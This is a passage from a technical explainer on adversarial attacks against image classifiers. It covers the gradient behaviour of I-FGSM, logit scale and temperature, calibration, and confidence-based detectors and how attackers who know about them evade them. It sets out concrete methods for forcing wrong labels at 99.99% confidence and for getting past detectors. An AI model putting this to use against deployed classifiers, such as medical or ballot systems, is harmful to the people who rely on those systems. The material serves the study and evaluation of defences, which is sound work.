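The slopes of the loss with respect to the logits show how fast the gradient shrinks as the target's score approaches 100%. To find them, differentiate the cross-entropy loss for the target, $J = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The first term contributes −1 for the target and nothing for the other labels. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit is that label's softmax output. Therefore

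$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

When the target's confidence is 99.99%, its slope is −0.0001, and the slopes for all the other labels together add up to 0.0001. The image gradient from the single-step derivation then becomes

$$\nabla_X J = -(1 - p_t) \left( \nabla_X z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_X z_j \right), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t}$$

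Here $q_j$ is rival $j$'s share of the probability not assigned to the target. These shares add up to 1 however small that remaining probability is. The factor $1 - p_t$ shrinks the whole gradient, but it is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of any slope, and I-FGSM uses only the signs.

The invented linear model, which has two labels, shows the effect. The gap starts at −6.8, and each step moves every pixel value by one level.

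| Iterations | Logit gap | Confidence | Loss | $1 - p_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.8 | 0.1% | 6.80 | 0.999 |
| 4 | −2.6 | 7.0% | 2.67 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 83.4% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 99.996% | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

The gradient shrinks by a factor of more than 20,000 from the first row to the last, but the gap still grows by 4.2 units every four iterations.

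After the label changes, I-FGSM needs nine iterations to reach 99.99% on this model, while ordinary gradient descent would need roughly 9,500 with a fixed learning rate that makes its first step as long as I-FGSM's.

### How the scale of the logits changes the score

Softmax responds to differences between logits, so multiplying or dividing all of them by the same number changes every percentage. In the usual notation, the divisor is a temperature $T$:

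$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature never changes which one is largest, so the image keeps its label at any temperature. The next table starts from images that score 99.99% at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Confidence with one rival | Confidence with 999 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.999999% | 99.999999999% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
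| 2 | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 2.5% |

Halving the logits reduces the score from 99.99% to 76% in the case with 999 equal rivals, although the pixels, the label and the order of the logits are the same. Even at 2.5%, the target is still the classifier's answer, because each of the rivals has only about 0.1%. (Engineers also adjust the temperature to improve calibration.)

Training also affects the scale. Once a classifier labels a training photograph correctly, scaling up all its logits lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so ordinary training tends to produce large logits. Label smoothing counteracts this by changing the training target. For example, it can assign 90% to the correct label, instead of 100%, and spread the remaining 10% evenly over all 1,000 labels, including the correct one. The loss is then lowest when the correct label has 90.01% and every other label has 0.01%,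 which corresponds to a logit gap of 9.1. Widening the gap beyond that increases the loss.

Inception v3 was trained with this amount of smoothing. However, smoothing penalises large gaps only on training images. An attacker who minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss can always lower it further by widening the gap. Label smoothing can therefore make typical scores less extreme without preventing an adversarial image from scoring 99.99%.

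Defensive distillation, a proposed defence, makes the logits larger. It divides the logits by a high temperature during training, and the network learns to compensate by producing larger ones. The temperature is then set to 1 when the network is used, so the larger logits are no longer scaled down. When Carlini and Wagner trained a network at a temperature of 100, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. With two labels, a logit gap of 0.1 gives a confidence of 52.5%. If that gap grows a hundredfold to 10, the confidence rises to 99.995%.

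These extreme scores didn't make the networks much harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the target label on every image they tried, with perturbations that were only slightly larger in most tests. In a separate test on handwritten digits, with training temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature was almost uncorrelated with the average perturbation size (−0.05). So the scale of the logits can change by a factor of about 80 while the distance to the border barely changes.

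An attacker can also keep the score low. In their 2018 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong labels at the same time, always giving the weaker one the larger push. The winning label's confidence stayed at about 0.6 while its logit kept growing. The images also fooled a second network more and more often, so their confidence scores were a poor guide to their strength.

### Where the gap stops growing

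The gap can stop growing before the image runs out of room inside the bound, even if the sign function removes the effect of the shrinking gradient. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo et al., 2023) tracked 50 adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with the cross-entropy loss. The target's average lead over the 20 strongest other labels rose quickly for a few iterations, then levelled off at about 10. After that, the logits of the target and those other labels fell together. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng et al., 2024) describes a similar pattern for a momentum-based attack with an epsilon of 16/255, in which the target's confidence on the source model saturates rapidly.

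Both papers attribute this to the vanishing gradient. But the size of the gradient can't be the full explanation, because both attacks use only its sign to choose each step. A logit gap of 10 is also too small for 32-bit rounding to matter much.

The direction of the gradient may matter more. Suppose the target leads one rival by 10 and another by 13. The stronger rival then has 95% of the weight in the gradient, so the attack does little to hold back the weaker one. When Weng and colleagues divided the logits by 5 or 20 inside the attack's loss, the gap kept growing. In this example, a temperature of 5 would change the two rivals' weights to 65% and 35%. (The logit loss, which uses the target's logit alone, also kept the gap growing.)

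The plateau is hard to reconcile with the rising logits that Ozbulak and colleagues reported in 2019 for the same type of network. They plotted the highest logit, not its lead over the others, and a logit can rise without increasing its lead. But Weng and colleagues saw the target's logit itself fall after its peak, so differences in the attacks' settings probably also explain part of the discrepancy.

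At much larger gaps, numerical precision stops the attack. A typical program computes the target's slope as $p_t - 1$, which becomes exactly zero once the stored confidence rounds to 1. With one rival, this happens at a gap of about 16.6. The rival's slope stays above zero for longer because 32-bit arithmetic can store very small positive numbers. It reaches zero at a gap between about 87 and 103, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers. Until then, the attack still pushes the rival's logit down, but the target's logit no longer affects the steps. Once both slopes are zero, the sign of the gradient is zero too, and the image stops changing.

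*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such exact zeros in classifiers that detect whether a ballot bubble is filled in. The test used a 20-step PGD attack on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly marked ballots, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a smaller network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the empty ones. The smaller network's confidence was 1.0 in both groups, but for the empty bubbles the other label's score still averaged about $10^{-21}$, which was enough to produce a nonzero gradient.

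Those attacks raised the loss for the correct label, so their gradient disappeared at the start, when the classifier was already certain of that label. A targeted attack has a large gradient while the target label's confidence is near zero, and the gradient disappears only after that label's score is extremely high. On the same ballots, lowering the loss for the other label should therefore give a usable gradient, as long as the program computes the loss directly from the logits.

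With lower-precision arithmetic, rounding error becomes a problem earlier in the attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a worst-case relative error for gradients of the cross-entropy loss. For a targeted attack that has already succeeded, this is the largest possible rounding error divided by the product of $1 - p_t$ and the gradient of the gap. The paper uses a rounding error of $2^{-10}$ for 16-bit numbers, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit and $2^{-52}$ for 64-bit. If the gradient of the gap is about 1 and the confidence $p_t$ is 99.99%, the error can be nearly ten times the true value in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 0.1% of it in 32-bit.

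They rescale the logits before each gradient computation to keep the gap at a suitable size. With only two labels, their formula gives a best rescaled gap of about 1.28, or a confidence of 78%. They tested a 100-iteration attack on 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Compared with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the rescaled loss lowered the accuracy of 14 classifiers by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The accuracy of the other fell from 79.12% to 40.12%, so the ordinary attack had roughly doubled its apparent accuracy under attack. Rescaling also redistributes the weights among the rival labels, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to rounding.

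### From "Alps" to "dog" at 99.99%

Dong and colleagues attacked two photographs that Inception v3 had classified, running 10 iterations on each. The model's label for the first changed from "Alps" at 94.39% confidence to "dog" at 99.99%, and its label for the second changed from "puffer" (a fish) at 97.99% to "crab" at 100.00%.

The method was a variant of I-FGSM with momentum, which Dong and colleagues call MI-FGSM. It keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows the signs of that total:

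$$g_{N+1} = \mu \, g_N + \frac{\nabla_X J(X_N, y)}{\|\nabla_X J(X_N, y)\|_1}, \qquad X_{N+1} = X_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{N+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ determines how much past gradients count, and setting it to zero turns the method back into I-FGSM. The method divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running total, so small gradients count as much as large ones.

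Dong and colleagues refer to the two pictures while discussing their non-targeted results, for which they used an epsilon of 16 and a decay factor of 1. Nobody, therefore, probably chose "dog" and "crab" as target labels. Both also appear to be shortened, since ImageNet's labels name breeds of dog and kinds of crab.

A non-targeted attack can reach 99.99% because it reinforces whichever wrong label scores highest, as with "cat" in the car photograph. If "dog" has reached 90% and "Alps" has fallen to 5%, the gradient of the loss for "Alps" leads the attack to raise the logit for "dog" with weight 0.90 and lower the logit for "Alps" with weight 0.95. Both weights approach 1 as the attack succeeds, so the gradient with respect to the logits doesn't shrink toward zero as it does in a targeted attack.

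The printed percentages also limit the possible logits. In the original photograph, "dog" scored at most 5.61%, the share not assigned to "Alps", so its gap was −2.8 or lower. A score that rounds to 99.99% needs a gap of at least 8.8, so the gap grew by at least 11.6 in 10 iterations. For "crab", the final gap was at least 9.9, but it could have been much larger, because 100.00% sets no upper limit.

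### Demanding a particular score

An attacker who wants a high score can ask for one directly. Carlini and Wagner do this with a parameter $\kappa$, which replaces the zero in their attack's penalty term:

$$f(X') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa \right)$$

The default is $\kappa = 0$. With a positive $\kappa$, the penalty keeps falling until the logit gap reaches $\kappa$. On a classifier with 1,000 labels, a gap of 16.1 guarantees a score of at least 99.99%, however the remaining probability is split among the other labels. On a digit classifier with ten labels, a gap of 11.4 is enough.

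The attack finds the perturbation by gradient descent. It writes the image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. Carlini and Wagner chose their penalty after comparing seven candidates on handwritten digits. The cross-entropy loss also succeeded for every target, but its perturbations were about 25% larger on average when the targets were random. Because the penalty uses the logits directly, its gradient doesn't shrink as the score approaches 100%.

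They then trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the training data and tested how often an adversarial example made on one also fooled the other. The success rate rose steadily as $\kappa$ increased from 0 to 20, and was close to 100% at 20. When the second classifier used defensive distillation, reaching that rate required a $\kappa$ of 40. On a ten-label classifier, any gap above 12.1 is displayed as 100.00%, so part of this improvement came with no visible change in the score.

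Li and colleagues apply the same idea to I-FGSM through its stopping rule. The attack stops only when the logit gap exceeds a chosen value $c$, and counts as a failure if the gap never gets that large. They attacked forensic classifiers that detect whether small grey images have been manipulated, for example with a median filter, which smooths out fine detail. The attacker's goal is to get a manipulated image classified as an original.

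The table shows results for I-FGSM on 500 median-filtered images. The source model was VGG-16, and the second was a smaller network designed for forensics. The confidence column is calculated from the softmax formula for two labels, and the last column gives the typical change per pixel value, calculated from the reported image quality (PSNR).

| Required gap $c$ | Minimum confidence on the source model | Success on the second model | Typical change, in levels out of 255 |
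|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.2% | 0.3 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 71.0% | 1.0 |
| 12.5 | 99.9996% | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| 13 | 99.9998% | 96.4% | 1.9 |

The scores in the last three rows would all print as 100.00%, although the success rate on the second model rises by 25 points. The logit gap is therefore much more useful to an attacker here than the percentage. In the first row, the typical change is less than half a level, so saving the images in an 8-bit format could undo much of the attack.

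The same value of $c$ can require very different amounts of change to an image on different networks, because their logits have different scales. When the small forensic network was the source model, Li and colleagues needed a gap of 100 to fool a third network with 85.4% of the median-filtered images. The typical change was about 1.8 levels, close to what a gap of 13 required on VGG-16.

Requiring a larger gap doesn't always help. On resized images, raising $c$ from 80 to 100 lowered the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on another network from 85.2% to 80.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack had moved some images so far that the second network labelled them correctly again. For one pair of networks, even the largest gaps they tried raised the success rate only to around 20%.

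Very large logits can also reveal the attack. In 2019, Ozbulak and colleagues set a limit for each label based on the spread of its logits on genuine training images, and flagged any image that exceeded it. Limits set by a common statistical rule for extreme outliers wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images in any of their tests. They concede that an attacker who knows about the limits can keep the target's logit below them. The attacker can still reach a score of 99.99% by lowering the other labels' logits, because the score depends only on the differences between logits.

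## What a 99.99% score does and does not mean

When a classifier assigns 99.99% confidence to its labels for ordinary photographs, it can be wrong roughly once in 10,000 times, and researchers can check this. For an image made with I-FGSM, the percentage doesn't indicate the chance of error, because the attacker made the image to get that score.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, of which about 80 should be correct. Likewise, among natural test images scored 99%, about 99% should have the right label. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

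$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

The probability on the left refers to images drawn at random from some source, such as the photographs in ImageNet. A classifier is therefore calibrated with respect to a particular source of images. Its calibration doesn't give the chance that one particular image has the wrong label.

To measure calibration, researchers sort test images into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

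$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m) \right|$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so their top bin runs from 93.3% to 100% and doesn't separate a score of 95% from one of 99.99%. Checking the higher score on its own takes many images. If 4,000 images score 99.99% and the classifier gets all of them right, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.075% (the upper limit at 95% certainty), over seven times the 0.01% that the score implies. Ruling out an error rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 such images with no errors, and the whole ImageNet validation set has only 50,000 images. So even for natural photographs, there is rarely much evidence that a 99.99% score is accurate to the last digit.

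### What an attacker does to a calibrated classifier

Suppose that a classifier is perfectly calibrated and that 4,000 natural images fall into its 99.99% bin. On average 0.4 of them have the wrong label. An attacker now adds 100 adversarial examples, each with a wrong label at 99.99%. The accuracy in the bin becomes

$$\frac{4{,}000 \times 0.9999 + 0}{4{,}100} = 97.6\%$$

The error rate in the bin has risen from 0.01% to 2.4%, although the classifier and its scores for the natural images have not changed. With 1,000 adversarial examples, the accuracy in the bin would be 80%, and among the adversarial examples alone it is zero. The accuracy depends on how many of the images come from the attacker, which nobody can determine from the classifier.

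Better calibration wouldn't make the scores reliable on adversarial images. The definition of calibration weights each image by how often it occurs, and perturbations like those of I-FGSM practically never occur by chance. Random noise of the same size hardly changes the logit gap. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on photographs and still be wrong on every adversarial example.

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for miscalibrated scores, has the same limit. An engineer picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a set of validation images, then divides all logits by it. Guo and colleagues state that this assumes the validation and test images come from the same distribution, but an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption.

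### How well calibrated classifiers are

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, the average confidence of a 5-layer network from the 1990s closely matched its accuracy, but a 110-layer ResNet's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Larger networks and weaker regularisation were associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy loss on test images got worse, which means the network was choosing the right label more often even as its probabilities became less accurate.

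Later studies found different results for newer architectures. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that the most recent, notably the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which are newer still and more accurate, are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, meaning they are right more often than their confidence suggests.

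| Classifier | Test images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

(The two papers form their bins differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

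Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on artificially corrupted photographs. As the corruption grew, the older models became more overconfident, while the calibration error of the newer ones fell because the shift towards overconfidence offset their initial underconfidence. Recalibration could then increase the error, as it did for EVA at the highest level of corruption, where the calibration error was 3.4 percentage points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

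None of these results involves an attack, and a classifier that gives lower confidence scores isn't necessarily harder to fool. If ConvNeXt gives ordinary photographs lower scores, I-FGSM may need a few more iterations to reach 99.99%, but the algorithm doesn't depend on the classifier's initial confidence.

Some current systems state their confidence in words instead of through softmax. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, and found most of them overconfident, though OpenAI's o3 was an exception. A percentage that a model writes out is generated text, so the arithmetic of logit gaps doesn't apply to it directly.

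### High scores for images of nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images that scored 99.99% confidence without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes a population of images and keeps the highest-scoring images for each label. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that looked like static or abstract strokes, but a network trained on handwritten digits classified them as digits with 99.99% confidence.

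AlexNet, which has 1,000 ImageNet labels, was harder to fool this way. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median score was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 labels reached at least 99%. When it generated regular patterns instead, the median was 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contain a hint of the object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but a person who didn't know the label wouldn't guess it. Following the gradient also produced mostly unrecognisable images with scores of 99.99%.

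Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra label for such images. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help the digit network. For the ImageNet network, one round lowered the median score from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

These images aren't adversarial examples in the sense used so far, because they aren't constrained to stay close to an original image, but they do bear on what the score measures. Softmax outputs sum to 1, and the usual ImageNet classifier has no label for "none of these". A score of 99.99% for "baseball" means that the "baseball" logit is much larger than the other 999, which can happen even if the picture doesn't resemble any baseball in the training set. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such a network estimates $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of a label given the image, and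 not $p(X)$, the probability of the image itself.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for ReLU networks such scores are unavoidable. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. For some label $k$,

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof relies on a ReLU network having finitely many linear regions, each of them convex. Once $\alpha$ is large enough, the input therefore stays in one region, where every logit is a linear function of $\alpha$. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the largest softmax score approaches 100%. The theorem assumes only the mild condition that no two labels have identical weights in such a region. Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect, because a larger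 $\alpha$ makes up for any fixed temperature.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. In their test of a CIFAR-10 network, random noise reached a score of 99.9% when multiplied by a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the results to the valid pixel range, 99.9% of the images still scored above 95%.

A theorem about infinitely distant inputs is of little use for explaining I-FGSM, which changes each pixel of a photograph by only a few levels. Both cases, though, involve moving the input in a direction along which one logit steadily outgrows the rest. The proof doesn't cover Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, which contain operations that aren't piecewise linear, so how they score such distant inputs remains an open question.

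### Can the score expose the attack?

The simplest defence is to reject any image whose highest score is below a threshold. This catches attacks that stop at the border between two labels, where the score is near 50%, but not attacks that continue until the wrong label scores 99.99%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on testing such defences, explains that an attacker who knows the threshold should spend computing time on the images whose wrong label doesn't yet score above it.

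On an ordinary classifier, a confidence threshold does worse than chance at separating genuine images from adversarial ones made with a full-length attack. Hein and colleagues ran 80 iterations of PGD on CIFAR-10 images with an epsilon of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels. In a randomly chosen pair of one genuine and one adversarial image, the genuine image had the higher confidence score only 3.4% of the time.

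Rejecting every image that scores above a set percentage would also reject many genuine images, because plenty of them score close to 100%. Ozbulak and colleagues avoid this problem by placing limits on the logits instead, but these limits work only against attackers who don't plan for them.

Attackers can choose the score over a wide range. *DNNShield* (2022) shows several adversarial versions of one image, and measures confidence by how many standard deviations the largest logit lies above the mean. One version reaches 4.18 and another 12, and the change to the image is invisible in both. To test detectors, *ML-LOO* (2019) drew the required logit gap at random for each image, so that the adversarial examples' scores were spread out much like those of genuine images. Three well-known detectors then failed to identify the adversarial examples reliably. The paper's own method, which measures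 how much each part of the image contributes to the answer, did better.

The best-known case against detectors is Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which examined ten detectors from seven papers. Some detectors used the pixels, some used values inside the network, and some used how much the answer varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not its parameters. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker.

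To attack with full knowledge, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function. Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ labels, and let $D$ be the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. The merged function keeps the $N$ logits and adds one more:

$$G_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_j(x)$$

If the largest logit is positive, the extra label "adversarial" has the highest score exactly when $D$ is positive. A targeted attack on $G$ that reaches its target label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. One detector recognised 98% of the adversarial digits made without taking it into account. The attack on $G$ evaded it every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

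Against attackers with full knowledge of them, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The detector based on random switching-off was the hardest to evade. Carlini and Wagner still got past it with 98% of their digits, but on CIFAR-10 they needed perturbations about five times as large, though these were still invisible. Its designers had added randomness instead of relying on the network's reported confidence, which Carlini and Wagner note "can easily be controlled by an adversary".

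Researchers have since proposed many detectors, often with impressive results. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that makes such results easier to judge. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts natural images and never accepts an altered version within distance $\epsilon$ that it labels wrongly. One can then build a classifier that needs no detector and resists attacks up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an image that may have been altered by up to $\epsilon/2$, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original is among those images. The accepted image is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so its label must be correct.

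The search would take far too long to run, but the argument can still be used to check published figures. For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the reported results imply a classifier far more resistant than any known in 2021. Given what happened to the ten detectors of 2017, it seems much more likely that the designers tested their detectors with attacks that were too weak than that they solved a much harder problem without noticing.

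### Training for low confidence

If a detector added afterwards fails, one could instead train the classifier to give low scores on inputs unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. During training, they searched around each one for the point with the highest score and penalised the network for that score. The table gives the highest score for each image, averaged over images, for CIFAR-10 networks.

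| Images | Ordinary training | Trained for low confidence around noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 63.3% |

With ten labels, the top score cannot be lower than 10%. The training achieved its aim and also lowered the scores of adversarial examples, although it had not included any. But a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the genuine test images would still accept 59% of the adversarial ones.

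Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained on adversarial examples directly. Ordinary adversarial training asks for full confidence in the correct label everywhere within the bound. Stutz and colleagues ask for less the further the image has moved. For a perturbation $\delta$ and $K$ labels, the training target mixes the correct label with an even spread over all labels:

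$$\lambda \cdot (\text{correct label}) + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \tfrac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

The tenth power makes the target for the correct label fall steeply as the perturbation grows. With ten labels, the target is 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of epsilon, and barely above 10% when it is half of epsilon. Stutz and colleagues hope that the network will also give low scores to perturbations larger than epsilon, which it was not trained on. They reject any image that scores below a threshold, set so that it rejects at most 1% of the correctly classified natural images.

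The evaluation used seven attacks for each norm, most of which searched for the wrong label with the highest score. The table shows the error among images that pass the threshold, counting the worst result for each image.

| Images and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, L-infinity 0.03 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
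| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 changed pixels | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

Both kinds of adversarial training used only L-infinity attacks with a bound of 0.03, so the gains in the last two rows are against attacks that neither network was trained on. The new method also had a lower error rate than adversarial training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 10.1% against 16.6% before any rejection.

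However, the CIFAR-10 network still gave a wrong label with an acceptable score in about two out of three cases under the attack used in training, and doubling the bound defeated it almost completely. Weak testing would have hidden part of this vulnerability. On the house numbers, the most effective single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6%, and only combining 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. Rejecting low-scoring images also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the system from giving an answer.

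### Calibration under attack in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers treat the score itself as something to protect, because an attacker may not need to change the label. If a hospital sends every scan scored below 90% to a doctor, an attacker can change whether a doctor sees a scan by moving its score across that threshold. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) presents attacks that change the confidence but not the label, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It follows similar work on images.

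*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to be harder to fool and better calibrated under attack. With an epsilon of 2/255, its version had lower calibration error and higher accuracy than earlier versions. The test used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed to cause errors, whatever their confidence scores. An attack that maximised confidence could give a different calibration error on the same model.

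Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, go further and try to bound how bad calibration can get. For each confidence bin of a medical image classifier, their limit on the calibration error after any perturbation up to an L2 size $R$ is

$$\text{error on unaltered images} + \text{sampling error} + L R$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the confidence for the images in the bin. They tested it with BIM (another name for I-FGSM) and four other perturbations at $R = 0.1$. On data like that used to compute the limits, between 90% and 99% of the bins stayed within them for the Vision Transformers.

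The limits are loose, however. For two of the transformers under BIM, they differed from the measured error by 0.45 and 0.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbations were also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of just 28 by 28 pixels, changes each value by about half of one 8-bit level.

Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L$ from the gradient at the unaltered image, but the gradient of a softmax score nearly vanishes when the score is close to 100%. With two labels, it equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit gap, so at 99.99% the estimate predicts almost no change in the score, even if the gap can shrink quickly. The sampling term allows for chance in the choice of test images but not for labels that an attack flips. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, and the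 limits it gives are hard to rely on for the images with the highest scores.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A 99.99% score does not imply that the attack nearly always works, that the perturbation is tiny, or that the image will fool other systems, though the phrase "the attack reached 99.99%" can suggest any of these.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Score | The softmax output for the target label, on one image and one model |
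| Success rate | The share of all attacked images that get the target label |
| Perturbation size | A norm of the difference from the original, with its pixel scale |
| Survival | The share of successful images that keep the target label on another model, or after printing and photographing |

In the targeted test by Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM almost always produced the target label on the attacked models, but rarely on the model held out of the attack. An image that scores 99.99% on the attacked models may or may not keep the target label on another model, and it can also lose that label when photographed.

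An attacker has to choose between a higher confidence score and a smaller perturbation. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, recommends using the smallest perturbation to study how sensitive a classifier is, and the highest confidence within a limit on perturbation size to test its security. A classifier that fails only against high-confidence attacks may look safe when tested with the smallest perturbations.

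### What a report should state

*Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) shows how little a high score can convey. It reports that targeted I-FGSM made Inception v3 give wrong labels with "near 100% confidence", in tests that used 20 images for each epsilon. The paper gives a step size of 1 and shows pictures with epsilons of 0.02, 0.08 and 10, but doesn't state the pixel scale. If the step size and epsilon use the same scale, a step is 50 times the smallest epsilon, and every iteration at that epsilon moves each pixel value to the edge of its allowed range. The paper describes the number of iterations only as a balance between speed and "interesting results".

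To interpret a high-confidence example, a reader needs to know the following:

- the model, including its exact weights and how the program rescales the pixels, because the size of the logits differs between networks
- epsilon, the norm and the pixel scale
- the number and size of the steps, the starting point, and whether the attack stopped once the target label appeared
- the loss, and any temperature applied to the logits
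- whether someone saved the image, reloaded it and classified the file, and in which format
- how many images the attack ran on, who or what chose them and their targets, and how many failed
- the spread of the scores, preferably with the logit gaps, since many different gaps print as 100.00%

The spread of scores matters because the image shown in a paper is often the one with the best result. An average can hide the spread too. If 90 images score 99.99% and 10 score 5%, the average is 90.5%, a score that none of them has. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) is more informative because it also gives ranges. In its attacks meant to hide dividing cells, the network's score for such cells averaged 0.96 beforehand, with a range from 0.90 to 0.99. Afterwards the median was 0.1 and the range was 0.0001 to 0.83, which shows that some images' scores hardly changed.

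An adequate report can be short, as in this example with invented results: "We ran targeted I-FGSM against Inception v3 on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, each with a randomly chosen target label. The model classified 962 of them as the target. We used an L-infinity bound of 16/255, 20 steps of 1/255 starting from the original image, the cross-entropy loss and no early stopping. We saved the images as PNG files and reloaded them before scoring. Over all 1,000 images, the target's median confidence was 99.98%, the 5th percentile was 71% and the minimum was 0.3%." To be complete, the report would also need the model's weights and preprocessing code.

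## Whether the wrong label survives on other models and in photographs

An image that scores 99.99% for its target label on the source model often gets its correct label back when another model classifies it or when someone prints and photographs it. Wrong labels produced by plain I-FGSM are usually less likely to survive either change than those produced by single-step FGSM, although I-FGSM is far more effective on the source model. Wrong labels from newer attacks survive much more often.

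### Transfer of one-step and iterative attacks

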